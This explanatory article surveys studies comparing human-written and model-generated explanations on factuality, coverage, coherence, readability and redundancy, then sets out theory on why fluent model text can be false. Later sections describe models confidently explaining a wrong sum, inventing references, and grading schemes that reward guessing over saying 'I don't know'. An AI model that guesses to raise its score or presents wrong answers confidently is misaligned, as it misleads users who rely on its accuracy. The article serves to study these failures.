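# Human-written and model-generated explanations: measuring factuality, coverage, coherence, readability and redundancy

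## What is being compared, and what does each quality mean?

An explanation is a text that says why something is so, or why an answer or verdict is right. Language models, computer programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, now produce explanations that read much like those of a teacher or journalist. Whether they are as good depends on which quality is being judged, since a text can read smoothly but be wrong, or be correct but incomplete. Researchers in natural language generation, the field that studies programs that produce text, therefore score several qualities separately. Five matter most for explanations: factuality, coverage, coherence, readability and redundancy. Fluency and source consistency also belong on the list because people often mistake them for one of the five.

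Three kinds of text count as explanations. An answer to a why-question gives the cause of something. A justification of a verdict gives the reasons for a fact-checker's label, such as "half-true", on a politician's statement. An account for a lay reader, such as an encyclopedia entry or a plain-language summary of a medical study, describes how something works or what a finding means. The evidence also includes news summaries, because researchers first tested many of the measurements on summaries.

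### Where the human-written texts come from

Some of the best-documented human-written explanations come from journalists. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses explanations from PolitiFact, a US website that rates political statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants-on-fire". With each rating, PolitiFact publishes a report, which averages 904 words in the paper's data, and a justification of about 89 words. For example, it gave a "half-true" rating to a politician's claim that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. In the justification, the journalists agreed that the nation's largest well blowout took place that year, but noted that two of the world's largest blowouts happened in the United States in 1970 and that, according to experts, far smaller spills have been devastating.

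Before the experiments, the dataset's creators removed every sentence from the journalists' explanations that contained words giving away the verdict. The "generated" explanations of Atanasova and colleagues each consist of four sentences that a model selected from the journalists' long report. Selecting sentences can produce a disjointed or misleading text, but it cannot easily introduce a new false sentence, as systems that write their own sentences can.

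Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, also write explanations. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings for 3,500 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. People wrote 2,000 of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000, and the other 500 are human texts whose wording GPT-3.5 had smoothed. The human texts vary a good deal. Brassard and colleagues describe one widely used collection as "notoriously uninformative to humans", and they commissioned a new set from crowd workers that was meant to be thorough. Specialists usually write the explanations of technical subjects. A finding that a model beats "human-written" explanations may therefore mean little or a lot, depending on who the humans were and what they had been paid to do.

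### True of the world, or true of the model

When a language model explains its own answer, a reader may want a true account of the subject or may want to know why the model gave that answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the match between an explanation and the computation behind the model's output as a separate quality, and stresses that a readable and persuasive explanation can lack it. Suppose a model answers that ice floats only because "ice" and "floats" often occur together in its training text, and then adds a paragraph on density. The paragraph may be correct, but it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers test for this mismatch with interventions. For example, they insert a word that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions that word. Comparisons with human writers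 concern the explanation as an account of its subject, and the qualities defined below apply to it only in that sense.

### The seven qualities

| Quality | Meaning | What a judge needs besides the text | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How grammatical and natural the text sounds, whatever its content | Nothing | "Ice float because less dense it." |
| Factuality | Whether the statements are true of the world | Knowledge of the subject | "Ice floats because it is cold." |
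| Source consistency | Whether a given source supports the statements | The source | The source gives only the density of ice; the text adds that lakes freeze from the top down. |
| Coverage | How much of what the explanation ought to contain it does contain | A list of the necessary points, or a text that has them | "Ice floats because it is less dense", with no word on why it is less dense |
| Coherence | Whether the sentences hang together in order and logic | Very little | "Ice is less dense than water. Therefore lakes are deep." |
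| Readability | How easily the intended reader can take the text in | An idea of who the reader is | "Tetrahedral coordination depresses the number density of the solid", for a ten-year-old |
| Redundancy | Content that repeats earlier content or adds nothing to the explanation | The question | "Ice floats. It does not sink. It stays on top." |

The table's sentence about ice fails on factuality even though ice floats and is cold. The false claim is that ice floats because it is cold. An explanation can therefore be wrong about a cause even when the facts it links are true.

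The third column follows an idea from *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020), which sorts qualities by what an evaluator has to consult: the output alone, the input from which a system produced it, or something outside both. Much of the difficulty in measuring explanations comes from what the evaluator has to consult. Anyone who can read English can judge fluency from the text alone, but judging factuality requires knowing the subject or looking it up.

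Researchers use these words differently, so published scores need to be interpreted with care. Belz, Mille and Howcroft surveyed 468 human evaluations and found that over half of the reports did not define the quality in question. The definitions that do exist conflict: some researchers define readability as ease of reading and others as fluency, and one group defined coherence as grammaticality and fluency. A later paper, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), compares three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency". One gives little more than the name, another means well-formed grammar, and the third means grammar together with correct logic, which mixes fluency with coherence as the table defines them.

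*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable distinction in its rating instructions, where coherence applies to all the sentences collectively and fluency to each sentence by itself. But fluent sentences should also be "non-repetitive" under these instructions, so a redundant text may lose points for fluency.

The same problem is worse for scores computed by a program. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation published from 2020 to 2025 and included a manual check of 50 papers that used automatic scores. Those 50 papers stated which quality a score was supposed to measure for only 21 to 36 percent of the scores they mentioned. When the quality isn't stated, readers have to guess what a higher score means.

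Even with good definitions, it may be hard to measure the qualities separately. Belz, Mille and Howcroft point to experiments in which ratings of different qualities, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlate at 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In some of these experiments, the organisers had deliberately collected the ratings separately. Perhaps systems that do well on one quality also tend to do well on the other, or perhaps raters form one general impression and give it as their rating for both.

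### Factuality and source consistency

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) draws the usual distinction between factuality, which is consistency with knowledge of the world, and "faithfulness", which is agreement with a specific source. Despite its title, the paper's method checks agreement with a source. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that researchers use "faithfulness" both for agreement with the given text and for an accurate report of a model's internal reasoning (the subject of Sun's thesis). The term "source consistency" avoids this confusion.

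A study of BBC news shows how far the two can diverge in human writing. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave trained annotators 500 articles, each with one-sentence summaries, and asked them to mark every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. The human summaries came from the journalists who had written the articles. In 76.9 percent of these, all three annotators marked at least one word. Information that was not in the article (an "extrinsic hallucination") occurred in 73.1 percent of the journalists' summaries, and misrepresentation of the article's content (an "intrinsic hallucination") occurred in 7.4 percent. In one case of added information, an article about the contest for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary gave it as 2016.

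That addition is correct, and journalists who know a story routinely make such additions. The 76.9 percent is therefore not an error rate, but it is not evidence of accuracy either, because Maynez and colleagues did not check whether the journalists' summaries were factual. They left them out of that check as "presumably factual", an assumption that is reasonable for the BBC but untested in the study.

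Conversely, a text that repeats a textbook's mistake is consistent with its source but false. The kind of explanation also determines which of the two qualities can be measured. A justification of a verdict can be compared with the report it is based on, but a free answer to a why-question has no source, so only factuality applies.

### The rating criteria of fact-checking research

For each of 40 claims, Atanasova and colleagues asked three annotators to rank one justification written by a journalist and two generated by models. The annotators ranked them on four criteria and could give ties. Others have since reused these criteria, which only partly match the seven qualities.

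*Coverage* has the same meaning as in the table. The explanation should "not miss any important points that contribute to the fact check". *Non-redundancy* means that the explanation contains no repetition or irrelevant content. *Non-contradiction* requires that nothing in the explanation contradict "the claim and the fact check". This covers only part of source consistency, because an explanation that adds an unsupported statement still passes if the fact check doesn't contradict it. *Overall quality* doesn't correspond to any single quality, and each annotator decides what to weigh.

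None of the four criteria covers whether the statements are true of the world. This mattered little when models only picked sentences from a professional's report, but it matters much more when they write freely. The criteria also leave out fluency and readability. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) added a fluency criterion, which combines correct grammar with "a coherent story", and computed readability by formula. The journalists' own justifications of verdicts on health claims scored as difficult, at about college reading level, so human-written text is not necessarily a good standard for readability. Brassard and colleagues ask their raters directly whether the stated facts are generally true. They also ask about new information and unnecessary information, but they group fluency, grammar and coherence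 under "well-written".

Annotators found the four criteria hard to apply consistently. Atanasova and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy and −0.1 for non-contradiction. Atanasova and colleagues attribute the low values partly to ties and small differences in rank. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the coverage ranking with three doctoral students and the same 40 claims, and alpha was still only 0.35, so the difficulty with coverage seems to be lasting. The low agreement on non-contradiction may be partly due to how the criterion was worded. A good explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim, but under a literal reading of the definition this lowers its rating.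 Jolly and colleagues later described the criterion as covering only contradictions of the fact check.

### An example: why ice floats

Two short answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" make the definitions easier to apply. Both are inventions for the purpose of illustration, so the faults in them are no evidence of how often people or models make mistakes. Text H stands for the human-written explanation:

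> Ice is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, so the same mass takes up about 9 percent more volume.

Text M stands for the model-generated one:

> Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice held together by covalent bonds, and it expands by about 9 percent. Water is densest at 0 °C. Because ice has a lower density than water, it stays at the surface.

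Checking a text claim by claim requires cutting it into atomic claims, statements that carry one piece of information each and that a checker can examine alone. M contains six:

1. Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. True.
2. As water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice. True.
3. Covalent bonds hold the lattice together. False. Covalent bonds join the atoms inside each water molecule; the weaker hydrogen bonds between molecules hold the lattice.
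4. Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes. True.
5. Water is densest at 0 °C. False. Liquid water reaches its greatest density at about 4 °C.
6. Ice stays at the surface because it has a lower density than water. True, but a repetition of claim 1.

Measuring coverage requires a different list, one of the points an answer should contain. Here the list has four key points: ice has a lower density than liquid water; its molecules form an open lattice; hydrogen bonds hold that lattice together; and the same mass takes up about 9 percent more volume. All four come from H, so H is the reference text, the human-written text against which researchers score a generated one. A physicist might want a fifth point, that a body floats if it weighs less than the water it would displace when fully submerged. H doesn't include this point, so a list of key points drawn from H won't include it either.

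## Do readers rate human-written or model-generated explanations higher?

Readers do not consistently rate either kind of explanation higher. They have often preferred a model's text to one by crowd workers or volunteers, and have usually rated texts by specialists and professional journalists at least as high as the models', but both patterns have exceptions. Researchers mostly use two designs. In a head-to-head comparison, raters see two texts on the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. With separate ratings, they score each text on one quality at a time. The two designs can favour different writers even when the texts are the same.

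### Crowd workers and GPT-3

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, with three collections of crowd-written explanations. Two of them, CoS-E and ECQA, explain the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. The third, e-SNLI, explains why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 250 items per collection, GPT-3 wrote an explanation after seeing 8 to 24 examples, and three crowd workers chose between it and the human-written one.

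The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer each time, because in pilot studies they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. Their results therefore measure how well the model explains a correct answer. They ran the comparison twice, first with crowd-written examples in the prompt and then with examples they had carefully written themselves.

| Collection | Examples in the prompt | Crowd text preferred (%) | Tie (%) | GPT-3 preferred (%) |
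|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers' | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | Crowd workers' | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | Researchers' | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers' | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's explanations only to those in CoS-E, many of which are poor. For a question about what results from applying for a job, with the answer "being employed", the entire CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". The paper's finding that people often prefer GPT-3's explanations therefore depends heavily on the comparison with one poor collection. With better prompts, GPT-3's explanations were rated as highly as ECQA's, but those prompts also depended on good human writing.

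Wiegreffe and colleagues suspected that raters might be choosing on surface features such as grammar, so they also collected separate ratings of individual qualities. GPT-3's explanations scored higher than the crowdworkers' on grammar for both tasks, and on factuality for the everyday questions. They scored lower on new information, averaging 0.1 against 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI, and supported the answer less well than either collection. Even so, raters judged GPT-3's explanations acceptable more often than ECQA's. Acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.17 with factuality and only 0.05 with new information. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that raters could accept an explanation that adds almost no new information.

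In a newer comparison, models scored higher than people on content, but the scores came from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and not from human readers. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal UNcommonsense*, had 26 graduate students explain how a picture could fit an unexpected outcome, for example how a backpack on a bench could lead to an arrest. On a five-point scale of specificity, the students' explanations averaged 2.29 and a language model's 3.46. When GPT-4o revised the students' explanations, the average rose to 3.63, but GPT-4o was then grading its own revisions. Specificity doesn't indicate truth here either, because a writer has to make up a story to explain the arrest, such as that someone hid drugs in the bag, and each invented detail makes the story more specific.

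What do the models' explanations look like when nobody sets a narrow task? Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, expected models to pick up the habits of the human explanations in their training text. Three raters examined GPT-4's answers to 200 varied instructions. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 answers. Of these explanations, 79 were selective, naming only some of the causes, and 86 contained an illustration such as an example. The raters marked one as subjective and none as misleading. (The paper's running text gives different counts, 61, 58, 8 and 1, but in both versions selectivity and illustration are common and the other two traits rare.)

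Kunz and Kuhlmann had no human explanations to compare these with, so we can't tell from their counts whether people select and illustrate as often. They may also have found no misleading explanations because the questions were easy, since a language model had written the instructions. When the researchers asked for the sum of 1/7, 1/17 and 0.54, the model answered 0.8117, but the correct sum is about 0.7417. When they asked it to explain, it gave a confident step-by-step account of the wrong result.

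### Journalists and volunteer fact-checkers

Journalists' justifications are a harder standard to match than CoS-E's explanations. *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) introduced hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS). This method prompts GPT-3.5 to split a news claim into smaller claims, raise questions about each one, and use web search results where its output indicates low confidence in the answer. For each of 34 claims, three judges scored the model's chain of reasoning and a journalist's justification from 1 to 3.

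The journalists and the model scored almost equally on coverage (2.65 against 2.63). The journalists scored higher on readability (2.75 against 2.44) and overall (2.69 against 2.54), and their largest lead was on non-redundancy (2.72 against 2.25). Zhang and Gao attribute the redundancy to GPT-3.5 repeating some of the smaller claims. The format probably matters too, because the judges were comparing a model's working with a journalist's finished text.

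With so few claims, and agreement between the judges of only 0.30 to 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, the 0.02 difference in coverage is meaningless, but the gap in non-redundancy is harder to dismiss. The paper is inconsistent about whether the claims came from PolitiFact or Snopes, another fact-checking site. No criterion measured whether the statements were true, which was also the case in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, the source of most of the criteria.

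On the social media platform X, volunteers write short fact-checks, called Community Notes, on misleading posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary users of the system. They scored "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Among politically moderate raters, human notes averaged about 0.79 and the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. In their tags, raters credited the AI's notes with more neutral language and better sources.

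Only 13.1 percent of the AI's notes reached the "helpful" status that makes a note public, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. X let AI writers add notes to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI's notes 22, and the platform's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

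*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports the opposite order, with 14.1 percent of AI-written notes reaching the same status, compared with 9.0 percent of human-written notes. Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes, which an AI revises in response to human feedback, reached it, but half of them had five raters or fewer. The share of notes that become public is evidently a poor measure of quality, since it depends heavily on how many people see them. The individual ratings in Li and Bakker's study are better evidence. However, the raters weren't blind, because X labels AI notes, and a note that people of different politics find helpful isn't necessarily accurate.

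### Specialists

Specialists sometimes prefer model-generated answers to those written by other specialists. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked 16 scientists to compare model-generated and human-written answers to questions about the research literature. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers spent about an hour writing each human answer. The scientists preferred the answers from OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers and revises its drafts, in 70 percent of comparisons when it used GPT-4o and 51 percent when it used a much smaller model. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search in only 32 percent. Asai and colleagues credit OpenScholar's success mainly to coverage and organisation. Its answers were 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which left more room for coverage.

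Physicians with long experience did better. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write 200 to 300 words on a clinical question, such as the treatment options for cluster headache. Three models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and the openly available Llama 3.1) answered the same questions from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Each specialist then rated all four answers to each of five questions that colleagues had written about, without knowing which answer came from whom. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started at 10 and took off a point for every flaw.

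| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Under these rules, text M about floating ice would get 8 for correctness, because of its errors about covalent bonds and 0 °C, and 9 for conciseness, because its last sentence repeats the first. Text H would get full marks for both. The method is transparent, but it deducts the same amount for every flaw, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a minor misreading.

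The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four measures and significantly higher than Llama on all but correctness. None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only 50 assessments of each writer, this doesn't show that they are equally good. Sonnet scored 0.8 points lower on usefulness (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). When the raters chose a favourite among the four texts, they picked the specialist's 26 times out of 50.

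The raters may have recognised the specialist's text. When asked which text a human had written, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even so, one rater who correctly identified the specialist's text thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. In their comments, the raters praised authoritative references, clinical judgement and writing that interpreted the studies instead of listing them. The models worked from abstracts alone, which put them at a disadvantage on some of these qualities. They wrote their texts in early 2025, and newer versions might do better.

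In a study of mathematics tutoring, a model scored higher than experts, but the scores are weak evidence of the quality of explanations. For *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o derive teaching guidelines from conversations that included expert tutors' replies, then use them to respond to pupils' mistakes. Its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and each score was an average of usefulness, caring and how human the reply sounded. A reply counted as useful if it led pupils to correct themselves without giving them the answer, so a full and accurate explanation of the mistake could score badly.

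### Five models from 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compares human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news reports, recorded research talks, and European Union legal documents in 24 languages. Summaries don't have to give reasons, so the results apply best to explanations that condense a source, such as a justification of a verdict. The results also date quickly, and newer models have appeared since these models wrote their summaries between March and May 2026.

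For each of 1,820 samples, three crowd workers saw the source with six unlabelled summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (coverage), faithfulness (source consistency), coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence.

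Liu and colleagues' raters agreed with each other far more than those of Atanasova and colleagues, with an alpha of at least 0.70 for every quality. This is partly because Liu and colleagues admitted only the 167 of 787 applicants whose scores on a trial set matched those of experts, and later dropped anyone whose scores differed too much from the rest. Their results show how careful readers judge a text with the source in front of them, and the public may judge it differently.

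To test whether the models had gained or lost from seeing the published human summaries in training, the researchers paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new ones. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five datasets. For the research papers, for example, the lead on informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' familiarity with the old summaries had hidden part of the gap. A simpler explanation is that the new summaries may have been better for the task, since their writers followed the same detailed instructions as the models and had up to two hours per text.

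Different prompts narrowed the gap between human and model summaries but did not close it. In a smaller test, human summaries won 71 percent of comparisons on informativeness. This fell to 66 percent when the models first had to list the source's main claims. On faithfulness, the human win rate fell from 68 to 64 percent when the models checked and revised their own drafts.

Human-written summaries had a larger lead on informativeness when the source paper was longer, 0.54 points for the longest third of papers compared with 0.18 for the shortest. The model-generated summaries were slightly more coherent for the shortest third, but the human-written ones were more coherent for the longest. These scores came from the five models that wrote the summaries, excluding each model's scores for its own summaries because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

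### True background that the source lacks

Some earlier studies found that models' summaries contained fewer unsupported statements than people's. Liu and colleagues argue that the method of checking produced at least part of this result. A check against the source alone treats every addition as an error, even a true one. According to them, people more often add background deliberately to help the reader, while models more often make something up as they write. If so, such a check penalises people for true statements. For example, it would mark down the journalist in the study by Maynez and colleagues who correctly supplied the year of the London mayoral election.

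To test the argument, the researchers used four automatic tools that look for evidence for each atomic claim in a summary. When the tools could search both the source and the web, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models', on a scale from 0 to 1. Without web search, the order reversed for the research papers. The human summaries of these papers, which were news articles for a general audience, scored 0.689, while the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. The human score recovered once the tools could use the web again, which indicates that much of what the writers had added was true.

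The reversal occurred in only one of the five datasets, the research papers. In the other four, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher even when checked against the source alone. The instructions for the research papers invited explanations of technical terms, while those for the other four datasets forbade outside information. The penalty is therefore likely to be largest where a writer has good reason to go beyond the source, as in explanations for lay readers. The experiment gives less support to the other half of the argument, that models' additions are mostly inventions, because a higher score for people does not directly show what the models added. The tools also used GPT-5.4, one of the five competitors, to judge the claims.

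### Vocabulary and sentence structure

Liu and colleagues also found that people used a more varied vocabulary than the models in every dataset. The simplest measure of variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, favours shorter texts, and the human summaries were shorter. But the difference persisted when the researchers measured variety within a moving window of text, which removes most of that advantage. People also wrote more complex sentences and attached more modifiers to their nouns. They rearranged the source material more freely and condensed it more than the models did.

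These habits were similar across all five models. Liu and colleagues suggest that simpler sentences and repeated terms make a text feel fluent, which would help explain the models' good coherence scores. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the summaries also differed in many other ways. Neighbouring sentences were closer in meaning in the human summaries, which one would expect to make those summaries more coherent, yet raters gave GPT-5.4 and Claude higher marks for coherence.

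### Why the results conflict

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to studies that ask for a single overall preference, since raters may then reward smooth writing and overlook missing content. The weak link between acceptability and new information in the GPT-3 study fits this explanation. But it can't explain all of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues' own raters also ranked the summaries overall and put the human-written ones first. Those raters had the source beside them and also scored four qualities, which may have drawn their attention to content. What raters are shown could matter as much as whether they give one score or several.

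The human text used for comparison matters at least as much. Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E but preferred e-SNLI's to GPT-3's, although crowd workers had written both datasets. The new summaries that Liu and colleagues paid crowd workers to write scored higher than those from models far stronger than GPT-3. Worker selection, instructions and time probably account for much of the difference. Results for experts vary as well. Answers that doctoral students spent an hour writing were rated lower than OpenScholar's, while the headache specialists' answers were rated about as highly as model-generated ones.

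The task can also favour one side. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields found the model's version better for understanding than the original summary in 73 of 92 judgments. But only the model's version was written to simplify, and some of the simplified versions lost technical precision. When the task was to write a very short summary of a paper, *Not too long do read* (2025) found that readability formulas rated the models' texts harder to read than the researchers' own, and even than the original abstracts.

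Knowing who wrote a text can also change readers' preferences. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers were offered three kinds of research abstract, and 45 percent preferred those written by a person and edited by a model. Human-written and fully generated abstracts got 27 to 28 percent each. The preference for edited abstracts came mainly from readers who knew the authorship, 55 percent of whom chose them.

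Newer models have not consistently done better against human writers. GPT-4o with a search system beat young scientists in 2024, but much newer models lost to human summarisers in 2026. These studies also differed in their tasks, human writers and raters, so they can't be read as a trend. Nor can a result for one model be generalised to AI as a whole. In the headache study, where only the writer changed, the gap in correctness between Sonnet and GPT-4o was far larger than the gap between Sonnet and the specialists.

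The effect of length on ratings is uncertain. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) studied generated explanations of why a system recommends something to a user, and found that people tended to rate longer ones higher, with a correlation of 0.46. Longer explanations may contain more content or only look more thorough. Text M has about 50 words and text H about 30, and M opens with a direct answer to the question, so a reader who remembers little chemistry could reasonably prefer it. In the recommender study, people gave the highest ratings to a type of explanation whose statements about the user's tastes and how the system works could not have been true.

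## Why can a fluent explanation be false?

A language model learns grammar and facts from the same text, but that text holds far more evidence about grammar. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word of existing text and is adjusted to make the actual word more probable. Every sentence is an example of how sentences work, but the birthday of a little-known chemist may appear in one obituary or nowhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs because they look different, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

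The text a model is trained on isn't labeled as true or false. A model can learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and complete it with a date in the right form, without having learned the actual date, and the sentence is equally fluent if the date is wrong.

### Recognising errors and producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation as a theorem. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood and assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so bad data can't cause the errors the theorem predicts.

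The theorem compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model learns from, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the classifier: a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. Then:

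error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and their share of the language.

The factor of 2 holds for both ways of misclassifying a text. Errors make up half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If an error is misclassified as valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. A valid text is misclassified as an error when its probability is at or below the cut-off of 1/|E|. A well-calibrated model has to put about the right total probability on the texts in that range. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest goes to errors.

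A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the misclassification rate were 20 percent and δ were 0.01, at least 38 percent of the model's responses about birthdays would be wrong.

A model that always answered "I don't know", or one that only recited its training text, would make no errors. But both would be poor at predicting new text, which pretraining optimises for. Kalai and colleagues show that when the calibration error δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model fresh from pretraining that made no such errors would therefore be badly calibrated. The theorem does not imply that errors are inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to decline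 to answer.

### Facts that appear once

How often a model misstates facts that follow no pattern depends on how often the training text repeats them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) linked the rate of false statements to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

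The model may well have learned the facts that appear only once in its training text, but the number of these facts indicates how many others the text lacks altogether. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a naturalist has caught many butterfly species only once, there are probably many more species they haven't caught.

The rule of thumb leaves out some corrections. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers 20 percent to about 8 percent with a million examples and to about 18 percent with 100 million, so the rule of thumb holds only for very large collections.

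Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the relationship. The rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples worsened calibration and, in some cases, halved the rate of false statements, as the theory predicts.

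Explanations contain names and dates, but they mostly state causes, which textbooks repeat many times. Text M gets two facts about ice wrong, though many school books state both correctly. Errors of this kind therefore can't be explained by the model having seen a fact only once.

Kalai and colleagues list other possible causes of false statements. A model may represent the problem badly. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the letters. A related model that first spelled the word out got the correct answer, 1. Models have also invented many references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because web pages and reading lists often repeat real ones. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Falsehoods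 in the training text are another cause. For example, some people who write about ice confuse covalent with hydrogen bonds.

*Innovation* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the 2024 version of the theory, which defines a "fact" as whatever the source of the training text contains. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This confuses factuality with source consistency. The 2025 paper largely avoids the problem by allowing errors to be defined as falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods.

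### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline where it would otherwise guess, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday scores more on average (1/365 of a point) than declining.

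Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average score for answering becomes:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

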